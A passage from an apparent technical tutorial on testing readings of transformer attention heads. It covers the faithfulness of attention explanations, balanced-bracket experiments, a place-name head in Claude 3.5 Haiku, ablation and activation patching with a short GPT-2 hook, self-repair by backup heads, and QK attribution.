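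Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention weights explain a prediction depends on the kind of explanation someone wants. A plausible explanation makes sense to a person, while a faithful one matches how the model reached its output. A weight on "waste" can be plausible whether or not the model's verdict depended on it, so an arc that looks sensible is evidence only of plausibility.

### From one attention layer to hundreds of heads

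In these classifiers, everything the model used from the text had to pass through the attention layer being tested. A language model has hundreds or thousands of heads, and the residual stream carries information past each one, so a word can influence the prediction through heads that a drawing doesn't show. This makes the ranking claim harder to defend for a single head than for the classifiers.

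Transformers also have the problem of mixed vectors, especially in later layers. In Abnar and Zuidema's verb test, raw attention matched the effect of removing words much better in the first layer than in the last, which fits the pattern in the 2019 classifiers.

The argument from equal predictions applies less well to language models. Many sets of weights can give a sentiment classifier the same score, but a language model assigns probabilities to tens of thousands of tokens. If an induction head's attention moves from "Lind" to another name, the head raises the probability of that other name. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that even in 2019, shuffling the weights was more likely to change the prediction when the model had to choose an answer from a news article. Serrano and Smith warn that their test doesn't suit language models, because removing almost any weights might change the predicted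 word.

Experiments on newer models similarly suggest that an arc can be important to the output even though its thickness is a poor way to rank tokens. In Cunningham and Muça Cirone's removal tests, raw attention weights gave the worst ranking of tokens outside the sinks. But Llama-3-8B became much less accurate on a pattern task when Crosbie and Shutova blocked its induction arcs.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) compares a model's attention weights when it obeys an instruction not to use a particular word and when it fails to, without intervening on the weights. On the prompts where most failures occurred, the model did not attend more to the forbidden word or less to "Do not" when it failed, although either could plausibly explain a failure. The forbidden word in the instruction received an average weight of 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it obeyed, while "Do not" received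 0.006 in both cases.

The result is evidence that total attention doesn't explain the failures. But the averages cover all heads and layers, so a few heads could still be part of the explanation.

### Many patterns for one task

Claims about a model's algorithm are easiest to test on a task with an obvious method. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses strings of balanced brackets. Each closing bracket must match the most recent opening bracket that is still open, so "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. A programmer would use a stack, adding each opening bracket to the top of a list and removing it when its partner arrives. The natural attention pattern for this method has an arc from each position to the last unmatched opening bracket. Earlier researchers had found such patterns in trained models and built a transformer that uses them.

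Wen and colleagues worked out which attention patterns allow a two-layer transformer to solve the task. They assumed that the first layer gives the second only the type and nesting depth of each bracket. A matched pair such as "()" has no effect on which bracket may come next, so the contributions of its two brackets to the second layer's attention output must cancel. Each bracket's value vector is the same for every query, so the contributions cancel every time only if the ratio between the pair's two attention weights is the same whichever closing bracket is attending. They call this the balance condition, and it doesn't require any arc to the last unmatched bracket.

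Uniform attention satisfies it automatically, because the two weights are always equal. The model only needs to give the partners opposite value vectors. For example, let "[" at depth 1 have the vector $a$, "(" at depth 2 the vector $b$, and its closing partner the vector $-b$. The brackets in "[()()" then add up to

$$a + b - b + b - b = a$$

Uniform attention divides this sum by the number of tokens, which changes its length but not its direction, and normalization restores the length. The MLP can use the direction to identify that "[" is still open and that only "]" can close it. If several brackets are open, the sum contains a vector for each, and the MLP selects the deepest. A heat map of this head would show only even shading within each row, paler from one row to the next, even though the model solves the task.

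The proof that balance is necessary relies on long strings. If each matched pair left a small remainder, the remainders from enough pairs would outweigh the contribution of a bracket that is still open. A model that predicts perfectly at every length therefore needs exact cancellation, as long as each bracket contributes something after normalization. For strings of limited length, approximate cancellation is enough.

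The trained models also used a variety of patterns. Wen and colleagues trained small two-layer models with one head per layer on strings of fewer than 28 tokens, with two types of bracket nested up to four deep. All of the models predicted at least 97% of closing brackets correctly, but most did not have the stack-like pattern. For a 16-token string, they measured the average squared difference between the attention patterns of models trained from 40 random starting points. It was 2.20 with position encoding and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 for patterns of random numbers. When they fixed the first layer to supply only type and depth, the difference fell to 0.24, so the variety depended partly on the first layer being free to vary. Models forced to use uniform attention were more than 99% accurate.

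The theorem shows that even a perfect solution can use uniform attention, so the absence of the expected pattern need not mean that these models failed to learn the general rule. Their accuracy did drop on strings of 400 to 500 tokens, but an extra training term that encouraged balance improved accuracy on long strings without requiring a stack-like pattern.

### Tidy patterns that do no work

A pattern can also suggest a method that the model doesn't use. Wen and colleagues trained other models to copy bracket strings, a task that needs no information from other positions because the residual stream already carries each token to the output. In a four-layer model with more than 96% accuracy, one layer attended mainly to closing brackets and another avoided one type of bracket. These patterns don't show how the model copied its input, though a viewer might take them as evidence of parsing.

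The example is extreme because the task doesn't require attention, and the hockey and baseball classifier hardly required it either. It shows that a tidy pattern alone isn't enough to show that the attention serves a function, but we can't estimate from it how often tidy patterns mislead in ordinary language models. Even in the copying experiments, some layers attended to the current token, which does help with copying, so not every pattern was misleading.

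Wen and colleagues limit their claim to the "myopic" methods in their title, which examine one component at a time, such as an attention pattern or a single weight matrix. They say their results are compatible with research that traces a whole circuit in a particular model, and that interpretable patterns can emerge, though perhaps infrequently. They also note that other researchers have often found readable heads in larger models trained on natural language.

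It is unclear whether those readable heads matter more than others. According to Wen and colleagues, Kovaleva and colleagues disabled heads one at a time in a 2019 study and found that the most important head in a layer was usually not interpretable. Voita and colleagues instead removed heads gradually while the rest of the model adapted, and most of the remaining heads had recognizable roles, such as attending to a fixed position or to rare words. Wen and colleagues suspect that the two studies measured different kinds of importance. Removing a readable head from a finished model may do little harm, even if that head is useful when the model has to adapt to having few heads.

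### When another pattern would give the same output

The strongest conclusion people draw from these experiments is that an attention pattern explains nothing if another pattern would have given the same output. This is right for some claims. If the film review gets the same score with the attention on "was", nobody can say the model called it negative because it attended to "waste" instead of "was". The conclusion also holds where equal weights do just as well for a whole task.

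But the alternative doesn't change which tokens the layer attended to, and it doesn't show that "waste" played no part. Wiegreffe and Pinter similarly say that attention can offer an explanation without offering the only one. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that several explanations may be valid, though they would prefer a model to highlight all of them.

An unchanged output may also depend on what the experimenter held fixed. If two heads both copy a name, moving one head's attention may not change the output because the other still supplies the name. Moving both could change the prediction, so the first result wouldn't show that either pattern was irrelevant. A match on one text is also weak evidence of a match on others. The adversarial models that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained are stronger evidence than weights inserted by hand because each had to imitate the original across a whole dataset.

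Researchers have to show for each head that other weights would leave the output unchanged. The 2019 experiments showed this for many texts in classifiers, but the blocked induction arcs in Llama are a counterexample. The bracket results raise a different issue, because they mostly compare different models. They show that knowing the task, or seeing the attention pattern, isn't enough to identify the algorithm. A researcher who also has one model's value vectors and MLP can still work out how that model tracks open brackets, even if its attention is uniform.

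## Testing a reading of an attention head

Some checks on a reading of an attention head take much more work than others. Writing down a prediction and running the model on a new text takes minutes, while tracing an attention score to its causes requires a trained set of features. It makes sense to start with the quick checks, because they may be enough to rule out a wrong reading.

Luger and colleagues used several of these checks on a mid-layer head in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the one with the odd arc from "Ivory" to "a". The tokens that give and receive the most attention in this head mostly name places, though some name people and teams.

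### Predicting the arcs on a new text

In a text that mentioned both the Nets and the Knicks, the head attended to "Kidd" from "Knicks" but not from "Nets". This contradicts the obvious first guess, that the head attends from a team's name to the names of its players. Jason Kidd is best known as a Nets player, so that guess predicts a thick arc from "Nets" to "Kidd".

A vaguer guess, such as "the head connects related names", would have fit this text, because both teams are obviously connected to a basketball player. Like the written rules described earlier, a reading has to rule out some arcs.

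### Controlled inputs

Ordinary texts differ in too many ways to tell which difference moved an arc, so Luger and colleagues wrote sentences with one item that belonged and one that didn't. From "Madrid", the head attended to "Messi" rather than "Modrić", although Modrić played for Real Madrid and Messi did not. From "Europe", it attended to "Zambia", the only country in the list outside Europe. This suggested a new reading, that the head attends to the item that doesn't fit.

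To test this reading, they generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in one country, though only four were. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. A head that picked one of the five cities at random would pick the foreign one 20% of the time.

A test like this should also vary the order of the cities. If the foreign city always came last, a head that attends more to recent names would pass. The test should control for text length too, since length produced a misleading curve in Balogh's first test of duplicate-token heads.

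The 98% result fits two explanations. The head could raise the scores of foreign cities, or it could lower the scores of the country's own cities, which leaves more attention for the remaining tokens. Suppose the scaled scores are 0 for the foreign city and −2 for each of the other four tokens, and the country can attend only to these five. The foreign city then gets a weight of 0.65 and the others get 0.09 each, even though the head didn't raise the foreign city's score.

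Luger and colleagues compared the head's query vectors for countries with its key vectors for cities, after subtracting each group's average. The mean cosine was −0.47 between a country and its own cities and +0.01 between a country and cities elsewhere. This supports the second explanation, a mechanism they call same-set suppression. In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its own cities point in somewhat similar directions (mean cosine +0.17), so the head's query and key matrices reverse the relationship.

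### Changing one word

Controlled sentences are artificial, so the next step is to return to a real text and change one word. The "Ivory" arc came from a text about a trip to Zambia, in which Ivory Coast was the only other country mentioned. If the head avoids matches, replacing Ivory Coast with Zambia should weaken the arc, and the weight did fall, from 0.87 to 0.08. Luger and colleagues then tried Lusaka, the Zambian capital, and the other 51 African countries.

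One can convert each weight $a$ into $\ln(a/(1-a))$, which is the lead in score that the key has over the rest of the row combined:

| Word at the query | Weight on "a" | Lead over the rest of the row |
|---|---|---|
| Ivory Coast | 0.87 | 1.9 |
| Median of 51 other countries | 0.27 | −1.0 |
| Lusaka | 0.10 | −2.2 |
| Zambia | 0.08 | −2.4 |

The ranking supports the reading, since most other countries kept more attention than Zambia did. But the lead fell by 4.3 in total, and 2.9 of that fall also occurred with a typical country that has no link to Zambia. Something else about "Ivory Coast" must therefore account for much of the original arc's thickness. Without the other 51 countries, a reader would have attributed the whole fall to the match. A swap also changes how common the word is and how many tokens it takes, which is another reason to try many replacements.

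### Intervening on the head

The checks so far show when an arc appears, but not whether the model uses the head's output. Testing that requires an intervention, such as the ablations of induction and retrieval heads.

Zero ablation replaces the head's output with zeros. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) warns that this can take a model far outside its usual range. If a head's output includes the same constant on every text and later layers depend on it, removing that constant causes damage unrelated to the text under study.

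Mean ablation avoids this by replacing the head's output with its average over a set of texts, and resampled ablation replaces it with the head's output on another text. Both preserve whatever is constant across the chosen texts and remove what varies. If every text in the set were about Zambia, mean ablation would leave the information about Zambia in place.

In GPT-2 small, one function covers all three:

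```python
def set_head(layer, head, value):
    part = slice(64 * head, 64 * (head + 1))
    def hook(module, args):
        z = args[0].clone()
        z[..., part] = value
        return (z,)
    proj = model.transformer.h[layer].attn.c_proj
    return proj.register_forward_pre_hook(hook)

handle = set_head(5, 1, 0.0)           # zero ablation
ablated = model(**inputs).logits
handle.remove()
```

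For mean or resampled ablation, `value` is the head's 64 numbers before $W_O$, averaged over other texts or copied from another run.

These methods can remove very different amounts of the same signal. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) places them on a common scale. Suppose one number inside the model is 3 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one. On the scale, 3 becomes +1, the midpoint 2 becomes 0, and 1 becomes −1. Setting the number to 2 removes the difference between true and false. Setting it to 0, as zero ablation does, puts it at −2, which is a stronger signal for "false" than the false statement produces.

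Researchers can test a narrower claim with activation patching, which means running the model on two texts that differ in one respect and copying some of the activations from one run into the other. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these finds the parts of the model that handle the person, but misses the parts that determine that the answer should be a country, because those do the same thing in both runs.

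Patching a part's activations from the changed text into the original tests whether that part is necessary for the behaviour, and is a form of resampled ablation. Patching in the other direction tests whether the part is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference between restoring a head's output and replacing it with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". In this circuit, a previous-token head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron combines the two words. Restoring only the head's output in a run on random words doesn't bring back "Prize", because "Peace" is still missing. Replacing the head's output in the intact run destroys the prediction, so the head is necessary but not sufficient.

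Two heads that each copy the answer independently are the reverse case: each is sufficient but not necessary.

A reading of the arcs concerns where a head attends, so it helps to replace the head's attention pattern separately from its output. For example, a head might attend from "keys" to the name in both "Anna lost her keys" and "Emma lost her keys". Swapping the patterns between the two sentences would change nothing, since they are the same, but swapping the outputs would change which name the head copies. A head can therefore matter even when replacing its pattern has no effect.

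When no suitable second text is available, one can spread the attention evenly. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) does this by giving every key up to position $i$ a weight of $1/(i+1)$, with positions counted from 0. This removes differences in attention between the available tokens but keeps the causal mask. However, a head that normally puts 0.9 of its attention on the sink would start copying an average of the text so far, and that new output could do damage of its own.

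| Intervention | Claim it tests |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | The model depends on something the head writes, possibly a constant |
| Mean ablation | The model depends on how the head's output differs from its average |
| Output from another text | The model needs the information that differs between the two texts |
| Original output restored in a changed text | The head's output is enough to bring the behaviour back |
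| Ablation with all attention patterns held fixed | The output matters apart from any effect on where later heads attend |
| Even attention | The head's choice of tokens matters |
| Pattern from another text | The two texts differ in their results because the head attends elsewhere |

Damage after an ablation confirms only the claim in the right-hand column. A head may have several behaviors, and the damage may come from losing one that the reading doesn't cover. Removing random heads from the same layer, and measuring the damage on unrelated text, helps rule out general disruption as the cause.

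### When removing a head changes little

A model may use a head even if ablating it has almost no effect, because later parts of the model can make up for the loss. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token. If ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has restored 0.3.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured how later layers compensate for a change to an attention layer, using factual prompts and a model with 7 billion parameters. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output from other prompts. When they did this in the middle layers, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logits. Some attention layers contributed more than before, and some late MLPs that normally lower the top prediction's logit lowered it less.

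The same effect appears when single heads are ablated on ordinary text, but less regularly. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated each head of Pythia-1B on a million tokens. On average, the model partly compensated for the loss of many late heads, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the prediction improved.

They also found that the final normalization can partly compensate for a removed head, even if no other head does. Removing a head's output often makes the residual stream shorter, so the normalization divides by a smaller number and enlarges everything that remains. They roughly estimate that this makes up for about 30% of the head's lost direct effect. Zero ablation changes the stream's length most, so it's the riskiest choice here.

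In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-2 small on naming the recipient in sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". They removed the three heads that contribute most to copying "Mary" to the output. The correct name's lead over the other name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the combined contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

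Removing the backups along with the three main heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the two separate removals added together. When Gong and colleagues instead removed only the main heads and froze the backups at their output from the intact run, the lead fell by a further 0.57. The backups had gained about twice that amount, so other parts of the model probably compensated for the freezing.

The amount of compensation depends on the model. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, used the same kind of sentence in six Pythia models. They removed heads that together contributed roughly the same amount to the correct name's lead, then repeated the ablation while preventing two groups of later heads from responding. One group was the backups. The other was copy-suppression heads, which attend to a name the model is about to predict and lower its logit. These are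 the results for four of the models, in logits:

| Model | Contribution removed | Fall in the lead | Fall with backups held | Fall with both groups held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

A negative fall means the correct name's lead grew. Someone who ablated these heads in the two smallest models would have concluded they were useless or harmful, even though they contributed 0.80 logits. In the 12B model, most of the lost contribution showed up in the output. On this task, a null result in a small Pythia model is therefore weaker evidence than one in a large model. The study used templated sentences, so the trend may not hold for other behaviours.

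Researchers disagree about what the compensating parts are doing. Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant until the main heads fail. Ahmad and colleagues argue that nothing switches on, because some parts already push against the main signal in the intact model and weakening that signal releases them. If so, the response should be gradual. To test this, they weakened the signal in steps in four language models as the models judged statements true or false. They tested 81 downstream parts, most of them chosen because their effect on the output was readable, and 68 changed linearly. For 52 of these, support for the right answer grew as the main signal shrank.

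The copy-suppression heads fit this account well. In the 410M model they normally reduce the correct name's lead by about 1.1 logits, compared with 0.2 in the 12B model, so there is more suppression to remove. The backups in GPT-2 fit it partly. They contributed 0.57 before the ablation and responded more strongly as Gong and colleagues removed more of the main heads, which looks more like a gradual response than an all-or-nothing one. But the linear trend covers only a limited range, so it can't rule out a threshold outside that range.

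In either case, researchers can check a null result by repeating the ablation with later heads held at their intact outputs, or with the suspected backups removed too. If the effect is still close to zero, the evidence that the head doesn't matter is much stronger. Rushing and Nanda remark that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to have this kind of backup, which would make null results for those heads more informative, but they call the evidence anecdotal.

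### Tracing the attention score

An intervention can show that an arc matters without explaining why the head drew it. For that, Kamath and colleagues introduced QK attribution in 2025. They first train a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each residual stream as a sum of features, usually with only a few active at a time. Since the attention score multiplies the stream at the query by the stream at the key, it splits into one term for every pair of features:

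$$x_i\, W_{QK}\, x_j^T = \sum_{m,n} \alpha_m \beta_n\; f_m\, W_{QK}\, f_n^T + \text{terms with a bias or an error}$$

Here $f_m$ and $f_n$ are feature directions, $\alpha_m$ is the strength of a feature at the query, and $\beta_n$ is the strength of a feature at the key. The error is the part of a stream that the features don't describe.

In the "Ivory" example, the pair that contributed most was an Ivory Coast feature at the query and a Zambia feature at the key. Here is the calculation with invented numbers, already scaled:

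| Query feature | Key feature | Strengths | Interaction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ivory Coast | Zambia | 2.0 × 1.5 | 0.8 | 2.40 |
| Ivory Coast | Article | 2.0 × 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Place name | Zambia | 1.0 × 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| Place name | Article | 1.0 × 1.0 | −0.1 | −0.10 |
| Bias and error terms | | | | 0.25 |

The score is 3.00. If the exponentials of the other scores in the row add up to 3, the weight on "a" is $e^3/(e^3+3)$, or 0.87. If the query has a Zambia feature instead, and its interaction with the Zambia feature at the key is −0.6, the first contribution becomes −1.80, the score drops to −1.20, and the weight drops to 0.09.

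Luger and colleagues still had to find out how the Zambia feature got to "a". The only earlier token related to the country was "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit. They ranked all heads by attention from "a" to "chikumbuso" and found one in an earlier layer whose OV circuit writes exactly the Zambia features that the place-name head reads.

They inferred this link from the earlier head's attention and OV circuit. A direct test would be to remove that head's output only from the later head's key and check whether the "Ivory" arc fades. Researchers call this path patching because the change reaches only one target instead of everything downstream.

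The account of the place-name head is still partial. In the controlled sentences, the country attends to a city that doesn't belong, but in the Zambia text the country is the odd one out. Other examples contain arcs between places in the same region with no odd one out, and some aren't about places at all. Luger and colleagues think same-set suppression is one part of what the head does with places, but they couldn't separate it cleanly from the rest.

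QK attribution can also reveal several reasons for one arc. Kamath and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text about "Aunt Mary Sue" that ended in "Aunt Mary", and the model completed it with "Sue". One pair of features matched "Mary" with "the token after Mary", as in literal induction. Another pair, which someone who found the first explanation could easily have missed, matched the names of aunts and uncles at both ends of the arc.

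The pairs suggest causes that researchers can test. In a similar text about "Aunt Sally", Kamath and colleagues suppressed the feature for names of aunts and uncles at "Sally", but only where it fed the attention scores of selected heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead. They had to alter about 3% to 10% of all heads, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of the others. They suspect that without the freezing, later heads had compensated by attending to "Sally".

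The method explains scores but not the competition between keys. Luger and colleagues point out that a head could follow the rule "attend to A if present, otherwise to B" by scoring A higher than B. Someone studying one arc at a time would never find that rule.

Rotary encoding causes another gap because it makes the score depend on the distance between tokens, which the features in the stream don't describe. The list of pairs can also be very long, since 50 active features at each end make 2,500 pairs. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) cautions that a rule based on a single pair may miss others that matter. It also says the features that determine the attention aren't necessarily the ones the head copies, so the OV circuit needs its own analysis.

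Two related methods are meant to shorten the list. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) split a head's query-key space into a few readable parts and attribute scores to those parts. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains the model further to use fewer arcs, then explains the remaining arcs through features at both ends.

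### Signs of a wrong reading

| Warning sign | Check that exposes the problem |
|---|---|
| The reading fits every text | Write down which arcs should be missing, then run a new text |
| The expected word is always in the same place | Move it within a controlled sentence |
| The predicted swap weakens the arc | Try many other words and see whether they weaken it too |
| The arc ends at an unrelated word | Trace the features there and find the head that wrote them |
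| An arc changes although its own score doesn't | Compare the scores of the other keys in the row |
| The pattern is tidy, but its use is unknown | Replace it with even attention or the pattern from another text |
| Ablation harms unrelated texts as well | Use mean or resampled ablation, and compare with random heads |
| Ablation does nothing, although the head's direct contribution is large | Repeat it with later heads held at their intact outputs |
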